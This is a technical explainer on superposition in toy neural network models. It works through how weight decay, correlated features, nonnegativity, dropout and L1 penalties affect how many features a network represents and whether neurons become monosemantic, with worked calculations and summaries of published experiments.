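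With positive γ, the roughly m features that survive are nearly perpendicular to each other. Decay therefore removes the crowded rare features and, with 39 neurons, most of the 760 or so strongly represented features as well. This simplifies the geometry but raises the loss. In the networks that keep every feature, the loss falls roughly as 1/m unless frequencies are very unequal. At α = 1.5, doubling the width halves their loss, whereas it reduces the loss by about 29% in networks close to the ideal of no superposition.

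### Features that occur together

Interference is only noise when features are independent, but words in real text occur together, and an overlap between their directions can improve the output for both. Prieto and colleagues studied this with inputs made from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature stood for one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and had the value 1 if the word appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 if it did not. They trained the usual toy model on about 1.6 million blocks and kept another 180,000 for validation.

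The learned word vectors were then plotted in two dimensions. With 200 hidden neurons, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons but returned when weight decay was added.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing the sum of squared weights that two kinds of solution need. If the network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, every feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to about n. But if features vary together so closely that the inputs span only m dimensions, the network can reconstruct every feature exactly by projecting the inputs onto those dimensions, and the squared weights sum to only m. For 10,000 words and 800 neurons, the sum would be 800 instead of 10,000. Each output gets part of its value from its own feature and the rest from features that accompany it. Inputs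 from real text fit into m dimensions only approximately, so the ReLU still has to remove some harmful interference.

Sharing a direction can reduce the squared weights even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. As an illustration, not a published result, suppose a network has two neurons and two features that always have the same value x. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 reconstruct the features exactly, with squared weights that sum to 2. The network can also give both features the same vector, with squared length 1/2. Each output then receives x/2 from each feature, so the reconstruction is still exact, but the squared weights sum to 1. The two solutions are equally good without weight decay, but any amount of decay makes the shared direction better.

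Features that only sometimes coincide show a gradual version of the same effect. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let c be the probability that one is active when the other is. Both have importance 1 and strength q, their overlap is g = W_1·W_2, and there is no bias. If both are active, each output is q + g. If only one is active, its own output is q and the other output is wrongly g. The total to minimize is

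2pc(1 − q − g)² + 2p(1 − c)[(1 − q)² + g²] + 2λq

and, until the two directions merge, the minimum lies at

q = 1 − λ / (2p(1 − c²)) and g = c(1 − q)

Without decay, g is zero, so the vectors are perpendicular even if the features usually coincide. Decay shortens both vectors, and the overlap then makes up for part of the lost signal. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.8:

| λ | Strength q | Angle between vectors | Output when both are active | Output when active alone |
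|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 83° | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 72° | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 0.58 | 55° | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 0.04 | 0.44 | 0° | 0.89 | 0.44 |

For independent features with the same frequency, c is 0.1, and the angle at λ = 0.02 is still 89 degrees. The correlated pair merges at λ = 2p(1 − c), which is 0.04 here, and beyond that the network no longer represents the two features separately. The merged pair doesn't disappear until λ = 2p(1 + c), or 0.36, while a lone feature with the same frequency disappears at 0.20. Correlation with another feature therefore helps a rare feature survive decay, though it may lose its separate direction.

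The trained networks also reconstructed some words much better in context than alone. Prieto and colleagues found that words connected with the Beatles were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network recovered more than half of their variance in validation text but almost none when a word was the only input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation blocks that contained it. The months showed a more regular pattern. January occurs more often with February than with August, and the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear readout recovered 98% of their variance, although no two were perpendicular.

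Surviving features are harder to count when the network relies on context to reconstruct them. In the ideal projection with 800 neurons, the average strength of the 10,000 words is 0.08, which corresponds to a length of about 0.28. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented only if its length was above 1/2, so their measure would miss most of these words even though the network reconstructs them in context.

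The argument about weights and the two-feature calculation both give good reason to expect decay to bring correlated features closer together. The direct evidence is thinner, because in their main text Prieto and colleagues show the effect through maps of a few networks and don't measure clustering across many decay strengths. Narrow layers also produce such arrangements, so clusters alone are not evidence of weight decay. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 neurons, used antipodal pairs with 6 to 10, and approached perpendicular directions with 12. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out.

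### When does each neuron get one feature?

Whether a neuron responds to one feature or several depends on how the whole arrangement of features is rotated relative to the neuron axes, which the angles between features don't determine. Rotating the hidden space doesn't change the outputs, the sum of squared weights or the sum of squared activations. So under a squared penalty on either weights or activations, every solution has rotated copies with exactly the same total loss. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so training may still favor certain axes even though the penalty doesn't.

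Requiring activations to be nonnegative removes this freedom, because a rotation can turn positive activations into negative ones. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, used this to explain why many neurons in the brain respond to a single property of the environment. In their model, the features are independent, have a mean of zero and range from −a to a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of features plus a bias that keeps it from going negative. The penalty is the average squared activity, which they call energy.

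A neuron with weights w_1 and w_2 is least active when both features lower its activity as much as possible, so it needs a bias of a(|w_1| + |w_2|). The square of this bias is 2a²|w_1 w_2| larger than the sum of the squared biases of two neurons that carry one feature each. This extra energy is zero only if one of the weights is zero. For example, suppose two features are uniform between −1 and 1. If one neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.6 and another has weights 0.6 and 0.8, each needs a bias of 1.4 and their total energy is 4.59. With one feature per neuron, both biases are 1 and the total energy is 2.67.

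The weight penalty is still necessary because, without it, the network could shrink all its activity and enlarge the readout weights to compensate. The theorem rules this out by fixing the sum of squared readout weights. It also assumes at least as many neurons as features, an exact linear readout, and inputs that mix the features without stretching some more than others. Under these conditions, every minimum-energy solution represents all the features, with at most one per neuron. When Whittington and colleagues trained shallow linear networks on six features, they got one feature per neuron only when they combined non-negativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty.

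A later correction to the paper added the condition that the activity must be a linear function of the features. Without this condition the theorem is false, because two neurons can represent one quantity without either needing a bias, if one is active when the quantity is positive and the other when it is negative. In the paper's counterexample, four neurons represent two mixtures of two features this way, with an energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear solution. Representing the unmixed features instead would take the same energy, so the penalty doesn't favor either set of axes here.

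A ReLU layer can produce such a code, so for ReLU networks the support comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers. Every layer separated the features when the inputs were linear mixtures of them, but only the later layers did when the team cubed the inputs.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that this depends mostly on which extreme values can occur together, and that the features don't have to be independent. For example, if two uncorrelated features range from −1 to 1, separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, and the squared biases sum to 2. If both features can be −1 at once, a neuron that responds to their sum needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2, that neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44,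 so it uses less energy than the two separate neurons.

In general, the best solution has one feature per neuron if and only if every weighted mixture w of two or more features satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j w_j² (min s_j)²

Here s is the list of feature values with their means subtracted, min is the lowest value in the data, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data. Each feature's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the middle term accounts for correlations, and the right side is the sum for separate neurons. The condition doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty. It holds whenever the data contain every combination of extreme values, even if the features are correlated.

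Dorrell and colleagues showed that removing a single data point can change the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. The same trend appeared in nonlinear networks. Removing corners of the joint range caused much more mixing than removing data from the middle or adding correlations that left the corners in place.

As an illustration, two equally frequent features that are either present or absent, with p below 1/2, meet the condition for separate neurons as long as they sometimes occur together and sometimes apart. The pair with c = 0.8 meets this condition, yet weight decay merged its directions at λ = 0.04. The results differ because Dorrell and colleagues assume perfect reconstruction, so the network has to reconstruct even the inputs in which one feature occurs alone. With a decay penalty in the loss, the network can make errors on those inputs in return for smaller weights. When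 Dorrell and colleagues allowed reconstruction errors, they likewise found that the network ignored very improbable data points.

Neither theorem applies directly to superposition, because both require at least as many neurons as features. They become relevant if decay first reduces the number of represented features to about m and the hidden layer has a ReLU. Two nonnegative activation vectors are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both, so if the remaining features produce perpendicular activations, each neuron can respond to at most one of them. Whittington and colleagues prove a similar result for categories that never occur together, which resemble very sparse features. Weight decay could therefore lead to monosemantic neurons by removing features, even though the penalty favors no axes. In the plain toy model, whose hidden layer has no ReLU, the same m perpendicular features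 could remain spread across all the neurons.

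## Does dropout reduce superposition or spread each feature over more neurons?

Dropout can do both, and in a small network the two effects are linked. Spreading a feature over several neurons lets it survive when one of them is off, but limits how many other features those neurons can represent. In the toy model, dropout mostly reduces superposition, although antipodal pairs withstand it well. Whether dropout also makes neurons more polysemantic is a separate question, with weaker evidence.

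### What dropout adds to the loss

The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear version of the toy model, where the output is x'_i = Σ_k W_ki h_k + b_i. Dropout multiplies each activation h_k by a random factor with mean 1 and variance δ/(1 − δ). The average output for a given input is therefore the same as without dropout. The errors from different neurons are independent, so their variances add, and the expected loss is

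clean loss + δ/(1 − δ) · Σ_k ⟨h_k²⟩ Σ_i r_i W_ki²

The clean loss is the loss with every neuron on, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over inputs. For each neuron, the penalty multiplies the mean squared activation by the sum of the squared outgoing weights, each scaled by the importance of its output.

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives this penalty for linear networks with one hidden layer, assuming uncorrelated inputs with a mean square of 1 and equal importance for every output. With tied weights, the penalty is then δ/(1 − δ) times the sum over neurons of (Σ_i W_ki²)². *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) follows learning with dropout in two-layer networks from start to finish. It studies how dropout improves performance on noisy data and doesn't cover superposition.

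The penalty favors spreading a feature over more neurons but discourages packing features together. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not published results. Suppose one feature of strength 1 has the layer to itself and is spread evenly over s neurons, with a weight of 1/√s on each. When the feature has the value x, each neuron has a squared activation of x²/s and a squared outgoing weight of 1/s. Multiplying these and summing over the s neurons gives x²/s, so a feature on five neurons has one-fifth the penalty of a feature on one.

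Now suppose n features of strength 1 share m neurons evenly. The squared weights at each neuron sum to n/m, so a single active feature with the value x has a penalty of n/m times x², again multiplied by δ/(1 − δ). The penalty is larger because an error in one neuron reaches the output of every feature that uses it. For five neurons, the expected squared error due to dropout, in units of x², is:

| Features sharing 5 neurons | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.5 |
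|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 4 |

If the network doesn't represent the feature at all, the squared error on it is x², or 1 in these units. With 20 features and δ = 0.15, representing a feature at full strength removes this error of 1 but adds 0.71, before counting interference. With δ = 0.5 it adds 4, so dropping features or shortening their vectors would reduce the error.

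When there are as many features as neurons, the linear penalty is the same whether each feature has its own neuron or all of them are spread out. Spreading a feature reduces the error in its own output but adds an equal amount of error to the other features' outputs. Spreading features helps in the linear model only if the layer has more neurons than features.

### How this differs from weight decay

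Weight decay charges the same price for each unit of feature strength, however many features there are. Dropout's price rises as the layer fills. Mianjy and colleagues proved that some rotation of the hidden space always gives every neuron the same sum of squared weights, and that this rotation minimizes the penalty. In the notation of the toy model, the minimum is

δ/(1 − δ) · (Σ_i q_i)² / m

so doubling the total strength quadruples the penalty, while doubling the number of neurons halves it.

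Rotating a linear network's hidden layer doesn't change its loss without dropout, so the best solution under dropout always has neurons with equal sums of squared weights. Five features on five separate neurons also satisfy this condition, so it doesn't require every feature to be spread over every neuron. The theorem also assumes that features are equally important and that inputs are uncorrelated with equal mean squares. The toy model's inputs have these properties only if features are equally frequent and rarely coincide. Dropout's effect therefore depends on the choice of axes, but in the linear theory it doesn't favor one feature per neuron.

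Dropout also treats rare features differently. For a lone feature on s neurons, the expected loss is

(pr/3) · [(1 − q)² + δq² / ((1 − δ)s)]

and the best strength is q = 1/(1 + δ/((1 − δ)s)). Frequency and importance multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the result. With δ = 0.15, the strength is 0.85 on one neuron and 0.97 on five, for a feature that appears in every input or in one of a thousand. A squared weight penalty would remove the rare one.

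This independence ends when features share neurons. The error that feature i causes in the output of feature j is proportional to how often i is active and to the importance of j. An unimportant feature therefore adds little to the penalty through its own output, and the network can represent it weakly without increasing the loss much. But whenever it is active, it still causes error in the outputs of any important features on the same neurons.

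A small case shows when it is better to copy an important feature than to store a second one. Let two neurons be available for two equally rare features with importances 1 and r. With one neuron each and the best strengths, the expected error is δ(1 + r), in units of the mean squared value. If the important feature takes both neurons and the network drops the other, the error is δ/(2 − δ) + r. The second arrangement is better when

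r < δ / (2 − δ)

which is 0.08 at δ = 0.15 and 0.33 at δ = 0.5. Intermediate arrangements might do better still, but the comparison shows how dropout can lead a network to remove minor features in order to protect major ones.

### Why antipodal pairs withstand dropout

The linear penalty overstates how much superposition increases the loss in the actual toy model, because the ReLU removes errors that push an output below zero. When only one feature of an antipodal pair on a neuron is active, the other's output is zero whether or not dropout removes the neuron. With zero bias, only the active feature has an error, and that error is the same as if the feature had the neuron to itself. Dropout therefore adds no more error per feature with ten features in five neurons than with five features, as long as the ten form antipodal pairs and the two features in a pair are rarely active together.

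Dropout reduces the advantage of more crowded arrangements. If only one feature is active at a time and biases are zero, a regular pentagon without dropout has an average squared error of 0.160, in units of x², compared with 0.200 for two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature left out. With δ = 0.4, the errors are 0.506 and 0.520, so the pentagon's advantage falls from 0.040 to 0.014. Both arrangements use the strength that minimizes their error. When several features are active at once, interference in the pentagon can more easily outweigh this smaller advantage.

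### Tests on the toy model

Pona (2023), in the blog post *Superposition and Dropout*, trained the original toy model with dropout on its hidden layer. The first test used five features and two neurons. With dropout, the network never progressed from antipodal pairs to the pentagon at any sparsity level tested, so it never represented all five features. The pairs also lay along the neuron axes, so each neuron carried one pair.

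Pona then trained networks with 20 features and 5 neurons. At high sparsity, dropout again reduced the number of features in superposition. At low sparsity, the result depended on importance. If importance fell from each feature to the next, the network weakly represented some minor features that it would have left out without dropout, and these overlapped with others. If all features were equally important, Pona saw only a reduction in superposition. With dropout, the change from few features to many was also much more gradual than the sharp transition without it.

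Pona attributes the reduction in superposition at high sparsity to the greater chance that dropout hits a feature spread over more neurons. Dropout misses a feature on n neurons with probability (1 − δ)^n, which for δ = 0.15 falls from 85% on one neuron to 52% on four. But each missing neuron also does less damage, so a lone feature's expected squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.04 as it spreads from one neuron to four. The reduction must therefore come mainly from the errors that features on shared neurons cause in each other's outputs.

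Pona suggests that the weak minor features appear because dropout shrinks the weights of the major features and moves part of their representation into the biases. Overlaps then cause smaller errors, so avoiding them reduces the loss by less. The minor features may also appear because they reduce dropout's error, which is proportional to a neuron's mean squared activation. Features that are always active keep this mean high because their values are never negative, and a minor feature with a small weight of the opposite sign lowers it.

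Suppose two features are always active and share a neuron with weights 1 and −0.2. The neuron's mean squared activation is 0.247, compared with 0.333 if the second weight were zero. At δ = 0.4, this lower activation reduces the error in the major feature by 0.058, while the second weight adds only 0.003 of interference. The same calculation predicts weak features when all features are equally important, but Pona didn't see them in that case, so the calculation can be at most part of the explanation.

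Dropout reduced superposition but also made reconstruction worse. The networks with 20 features used a dropout rate of 0.4, which Pona calls quite aggressive, and their loss was higher than without dropout. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both loss and superposition. More training didn't eliminate the difference in loss. Pona also stopped training a network without dropout when its loss matched the dropout network's, and it still had much more superposition. This result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that dropout only slows training and the network hasn't yet learned its overlapping features.

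A second test, in the blog post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, complicates the result about neuron axes. It used equally important features and measured how the whole arrangement was rotated by the direction of the longest feature vector. In networks with two neurons and no dropout, this vector pointed in every direction equally often, as expected of a model without preferred axes. With features active in 20% of inputs, low dropout rates turned the vectors away from the axes, and the vectors lined up with single neurons only above a rate of about 50%. Larger networks also showed alignment only at such high rates, and the effect was weak or absent with dense inputs.

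The post doesn't explain the change of direction. A calculation for two antipodal pairs on two neurons suggests why the outcome might be so delicate. If one feature is active at a time and biases are zero, the expected error from dropout is the same at every rotation. Spreading a feature over both neurons reduces the error in its own output but adds an equal amount of error to the other pair's outputs. If one feature from each pair is active, the arrangement at 45 degrees to the axes has a slightly lower error than the aligned one. This fits the behaviour at low dropout rates, but it doesn't explain the alignment above 50%, since the 45-degree arrangement has the lower error at every rate.

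In the second test, dropout also generally reduced superposition. The exceptions were at low dropout rates and certain levels of sparsity, where dropout lowered the number of dimensions per feature, D*, which means more superposition. The post speculates that dropout makes the network less likely to settle into the regular shapes that normally persist over a range of sparsity.

Both posts plot D*, which is weak evidence on its own because it also rises when feature vectors shorten. At δ = 0.4, the best strength for a feature in an antipodal pair is about 0.6, which raises D* from 0.5 to 0.83 even though the network still represents every feature. Pona's plots of individual feature strengths and overlaps are better evidence because they show directly that features are missing.

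### Counting features through a sparse autoencoder

These tests depend on knowing the true features. To measure superposition where they are unknown, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate how evenly its entries share the total activation. If a_i is the total activation of entry i over all inputs, its share is

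P_i = a_i / Σ_j a_j

and the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i P_i log P_i)

The expression in the exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Ten entries with equal shares give F = 10, and entries that are never active contribute nothing. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

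F can be lower than the number of entries in use. If one of ten entries has half the total activation and the other nine share the rest equally, F is 6. A fall in F can therefore mean that features have disappeared or that activation has become more concentrated in a few of them. F also depends on the autoencoder's size and L1 penalty, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings.

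They validated the measure on 100 toy models with the 20 features, 5 neurons and falling importance that Elhage and colleagues had used, over a wide range of sparsity. They calculated a reference value for each model from its weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 entries on 10,000 of the model's activation vectors, without using the true features. The values of F from the autoencoders correlated with the reference values at 0.94. A measure based on the sum of squared weights worked as well on the toy models' weights but failed on the autoencoders' weights.

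This shows that F can track changes in superposition caused by sparsity. It is weaker support for using F to study dropout, because the correlation can be high even if the absolute counts are wrong, and dropout could change activation sizes in ways that sparsity doesn't. Very strong L1 penalties and very large autoencoders also made the measure less reliable.

### Dropout in networks that learn parity

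Bereska and colleagues then used F to study dropout in networks that learn a small classification problem called multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 random bits, divided into three groups of four, and three more values that select one of the groups. The network must report whether the selected group contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and repeated each setting with several random starting points.

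As dropout increased, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones. The formula for the linear penalty predicts this difference, because the penalty for a fixed set of features is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each important feature onto several neurons, which leaves less room for other features. They build on the idea in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that features compete for a limited number of dimensions.

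However, accuracy fell along with the number of features, which makes the result hard to interpret. A network that knows only three of the four bits can do no better than guess their parity. If it fails to learn one of the three groups, it can lack all the features for that group, whether or not it stores the others redundantly. Narrow networks have the fewest neurons to spare, so they may be the most likely to fail when dropout turns many off. Pona's comparison at equal loss addressed this problem in the toy model. The parity experiment would need a similar control, such as a comparison among networks that solve all three tasks.

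A fall in F also isn't always a fall in superposition. By the measure's definition, a layer is in superposition only if F is greater than its number of neurons. A layer with 128 neurons and 60 effective features is therefore not in superposition, and a fall in F to 30 would not reduce it. Bereska and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and the redundancy explanation as a proposal. One could test that explanation by checking whether each remaining feature occupies more neurons as dropout rises.

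Like dropout, adversarial training disturbs the network during training, by altering inputs slightly to cause as much error as possible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that toy models trained this way dropped more features at every level of sparsity, and that the missing features were those with the most harmful interference. But when Bereska and colleagues applied F to larger networks trained on images, the effect depended on capacity. Adversarial training usually reduced the number of features in narrow networks and on hard tasks, but increased it in wide networks on easy tasks. The losses under dropout may likewise depend on how crowded the layer is.

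### The case for redundant, polysemantic neurons

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats a network as a noisy communication channel, with dropout as the noise. If a single neuron carries a piece of information, dropping that neuron erases it. A densely packed superposition code also loses information, because it has no spare capacity to correct errors. A code that spreads each feature redundantly over several neurons can recover from the loss. The paper therefore concludes that dropout should discourage monosemantic neurons. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies the same interpretation to language models.

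Marshall and Kirchner support the argument by calculating how much information can pass through several layers of dropout. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout. If the code has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction δ of what remains, so the capacity after N layers is about C(1 − δ)^N. With error correction, the network can pass about C(1 − δ) through all the layers. At δ = 0.2 and N = 5, the network keeps about 33% of the original capacity without redundancy and 80% with error correction. They also trained a deep network to preserve its input and found that it avoided the exponential loss of capacity, which shows that gradient descent can find a redundant code in at least some settings.

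Marshall and Kirchner's main experiment on dropout used an image autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured how the variance of a layer's activations was distributed over perpendicular directions. As dropout increased, a few directions held more of the variance, and in the later layers the drop from high-variance to low-variance directions became more abrupt. Random projections of the activations (sums with random weights) also explained more of the variance in the input. They interpret these results as signs of a more redundant code.

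These measurements don't count how many features each neuron responds to. Rotating the activations doesn't change the variances along these directions, so a layer of only monosemantic or only polysemantic neurons could produce the same result. The experiment supports redundancy, but the link from redundancy to polysemantic neurons is theoretical. We would also expect activations to vary along fewer directions if dropout had removed features. On this point, the evidence from Marshall and Kirchner agrees with that from Bereska and colleagues.

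### How both findings can hold

Redundancy, polysemantic neurons and superposition can occur separately, as examples with four neurons illustrate. The last column gives the expected squared error that dropout causes when one feature of strength 1 is active, in units of δx²/(1 − δ). The output has a ReLU and the biases are zero.

| Arrangement | Polysemantic neurons? | Superposition? | Error from dropout |
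|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, one per neuron | No | No | 1 |
| 4 features, each spread over all neurons | Yes | No | 0.63 |
| 2 features, each on its own 2 neurons | No | No | 0.50 |
| 2 features, each spread over all neurons | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| 8 features, one antipodal pair per neuron | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The features that spread over all neurons have a weight of 1/2 or −1/2 on each neuron, with signs that make their directions perpendicular. Spreading two or four features this way lowers the error because the ReLU removes about half of the errors they cause in each other's outputs. Dropout can therefore favor polysemantic neurons in a layer without superposition, as Marshall and Kirchner argue. Going from four features to two lowers the error further, whether or not the neurons are polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues have this reduction in error in mind when they suggest that networks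 remove features to make room for redundancy.

Copying a feature onto two neurons of its own also protects it from dropout, so redundancy doesn't require polysemantic neurons. Marshall and Kirchner's diagram of a monosemantic code omits this case because it assigns each input exactly one neuron. In the linear theory, mixing features becomes useful when they can't divide the neurons equally. With three features and four neurons, the total penalty is 2.5 if one feature takes two neurons and the others take one each, but 2.25 if all three spread evenly over all four neurons.

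The capacity argument also predicts fewer features. Marshall and Kirchner found that the toy model without dropout needs roughly p neurons per feature, where p is the fraction of inputs in which the feature is active. This is close to what an optimal code would need. By this rule, 5 neurons could hold about 50 features that are each active in 10% of inputs. If dropout reduces capacity to 1 − δ of its original value, the number falls to about 43 at δ = 0.15 and 25 at δ = 0.5, even with the best possible error correction. The toy model's simple readout can't do arbitrary error correction, so it could lose more features than this.

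In the toy model, the evidence that dropout removes features is clearer than the evidence that it spreads them over more neurons. In Pona's networks, features disappeared and the remaining pairs lay on single neurons. In the other test, low dropout rates turned features away from the axes, but high rates had the reverse effect. The table may partly explain why these results differ from Marshall and Kirchner's prediction, because spreading antipodal pairs over more neurons does not reduce the error. Eight features in four pairs have an error of 1 whether each pair has its own neuron or all the pairs are spread across the whole layer. In a layer already full of such pairs, dropout is unlikely to make features redundant unless some of them are unimportant enough to drop.

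## Does an L1 penalty produce one feature per neuron?

An L1 penalty on hidden activations pushes each feature onto a single neuron, but it doesn't reliably keep other features off that neuron. Elhage and colleagues, who found that it easily removes superposition in their toy models at the cost of a higher loss, interpret it as killing features below a threshold of importance, especially features that don't lie along single neurons. Calculations on the toy model support this interpretation, but they also show that antipodal pairs can survive the penalty. (The calculations are illustrations, not published results, except where a source is named.)

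### Which features disappear

Suppose one feature of importance r has a neuron to itself, with weight a, and the network has no bias. When the feature has the value x, the activation is ax and the output is a²x. Since x averages 1/2 and x² averages 1/3 when the feature is active, the total to minimize is

p [ r(1 − a²)²/3 + λa/2 ]

The frequency p multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the best weight. A rare feature seldom reduces the error, but it also seldom adds to the penalty. Weight decay, by contrast, removes a feature when the product pr is too small. Under the L1 penalty only the ratio of λ to r matters:

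| λ / r | Best strength q = a² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.73 or above | 0 |

When the L1 coefficient λ reaches about 0.73r, a feature's best strength q drops abruptly from 2/3 to 0, whereas under weight decay it falls gradually to 0. The drop is abrupt because the L1 penalty is proportional to √q, while the reduction in error from a weak feature is proportional to q. For a very weak feature, the penalty is therefore always larger than the reduction in error.

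Because of the jump, the result depends on where training starts. With λ = 0.1 and r = 1, a weight that starts below about 0.04 shrinks to zero, even though the best weight is 0.98. A feature that is already strong can persist until λ reaches about 1.03r, even though dropping it would lower the total loss once λ passes 0.73r.

With a bias, the threshold depends on how often a feature is active, but in the opposite direction from weight decay. The bias can output a dropped feature's average value, which is a better guess if the feature is usually active. The threshold becomes 0.73r(1 − 3p/4), which is almost unchanged for rare features but falls to 0.18r for a feature that is always active.

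These thresholds fit what Elhage and colleagues report. Their example has 20 features and 5 neurons, and each feature is 30% less important than the one before. If the first feature has importance 1 and we ignore interference, any λ between about 0.12 and 0.17 leaves exactly five features, enough for one per neuron. The loss is higher because fifteen features are missing and the remaining five are weaker. At λ = 0.15, their strengths run from 0.94 down to 0.72.

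### Why the penalty lines features up with neurons

A feature of strength a² spread evenly over s neurons has a weight of a/√s on each. Its absolute activations sum to √s · ax, so the penalty is √s times as large as it would be on one neuron. The threshold falls to 0.51r for a feature on two neurons and 0.36r on four, so features that aren't aligned with neurons disappear first.

The case of two features on two neurons is slightly more complicated because activations of opposite sign can cancel. If both features are active and each is spread over both neurons, their contributions add on one neuron and partly cancel on the other. The table gives the average sum of absolute activations for three arrangements of two independent features at full strength.

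| Arrangement | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Both spread over two neurons, at 45° to the axes | 0.137 | 0.94 |
| Antipodal pair on one neuron | 0.093 | 0.33 |

Of the first two arrangements, giving each feature its own neuron has the lower L1 penalty when p is below about 0.88, so the penalty favors basis alignment unless inputs are very dense.

More crowded arrangements can't put every feature on its own axis. In a regular pentagon on two neurons, the absolute activations sum to at least 1.26 times the length of the active feature's vector, averaged over the five features. An alternative is to place four features in two antipodal pairs along the axes and leave out the fifth. With equal importance, zero biases and one active feature at a time, the pentagon has the lower total loss only up to λ of about 0.075. Beyond that the pairs are better, and they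 remain worthwhile until λ is nearly ten times as large.

When the pentagon changes to pairs, the reconstruction error rises by about a quarter at once, because a whole feature disappears. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a light L1 penalty could reduce superposition while barely increasing the loss, since small changes from the amount of superposition a network settles on have little effect on the loss. That reasoning holds for small changes in weights, but not for this jump. A large network with many features might lose them a few at a time, which would make the change look smoother.

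### Why antipodal pairs survive

The L1 penalty on activations is no larger when two features share a neuron as an antipodal pair than when each has its own neuron. If one feature is active, the sum of absolute activations is the same in both arrangements. If both are active, they partly cancel on the shared neuron, so the pair has the smaller penalty. Separating the pair reduces only the reconstruction error, and only on inputs where both features are active.

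When neurons are plentiful, this error is usually enough to make separate neurons better. For two rare features of importance 1, separate neurons give the lower total loss when λ is below about 0.60. Between 0.60 and 0.73, sharing one neuron is better even when a second is available, because cancellation reduces the penalty by more than sharing increases the error.

When there are fewer neurons than features, some features have to share a neuron or disappear. Adding a rare feature of importance r to an occupied neuron, with the opposite sign, reduces the total loss, including the penalty, as long as λ is below about 0.73r. The threshold is the same for an empty neuron. If the features are equally important, the penalty therefore leaves every pair intact until λ is large enough to remove all the features. The penalty can produce one feature per neuron in this model only if importance falls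 off enough that some λ keeps the most important features, one for each neuron, and removes the rest.

A ReLU on the hidden layer prevents two features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs, because it sets the negative activation to zero. They can share the neuron only if both have positive weights, a and b. Suppose the features are equally important and never occur together, and the model has tied weights and zero biases. The squared error then depends only on a² + b² and is lowest when this sum is 1, so sharing the neuron equally gives the same error as keeping one feature and dropping the other. The L1 penalty is proportional to a + b, which for a fixed a² + b² is smallest when one of the weights is zero, so the penalty favors a monosemantic neuron.

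### Penalizing weights instead of activations

If the L1 penalty applies to weights, frequency matters again, as it does under weight decay. For one feature on one neuron, the total is

pr(1 − a²)²/3 + λa

and the feature disappears when λ exceeds about 0.36pr. With r = 1 and λ = 0.01, this removes features with a frequency below about 0.028, compared with 0.015 under weight decay with the same λ. The strength again jumps from 2/3 to 0.

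The L1 penalty on weights favors basis alignment however dense the inputs are, because it doesn't depend on activations that could cancel. An antipodal pair incurs exactly the same penalty as two dedicated neurons. Dedicated neurons are better whenever they are available and the two features sometimes occur together, but the penalty doesn't contribute to that advantage.

### How a separate readout avoids the penalty

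All these thresholds assume tied weights, so a smaller activation also means a weaker readout. Most networks have separate weights into and out of a neuron. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that, in a small model that computes absolute values, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change what the model computes.

The network can avoid an L1 penalty on activations by rescaling its weights. Let u be the incoming weight and v the outgoing weight, so that the output is uvx and the average penalty is λpu/2. Halving u and doubling v halves the penalty without changing the output. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as desired, without removing a feature or moving it to another neuron. As the penalty shrinks, so does the pressure on features to align with individual neurons.

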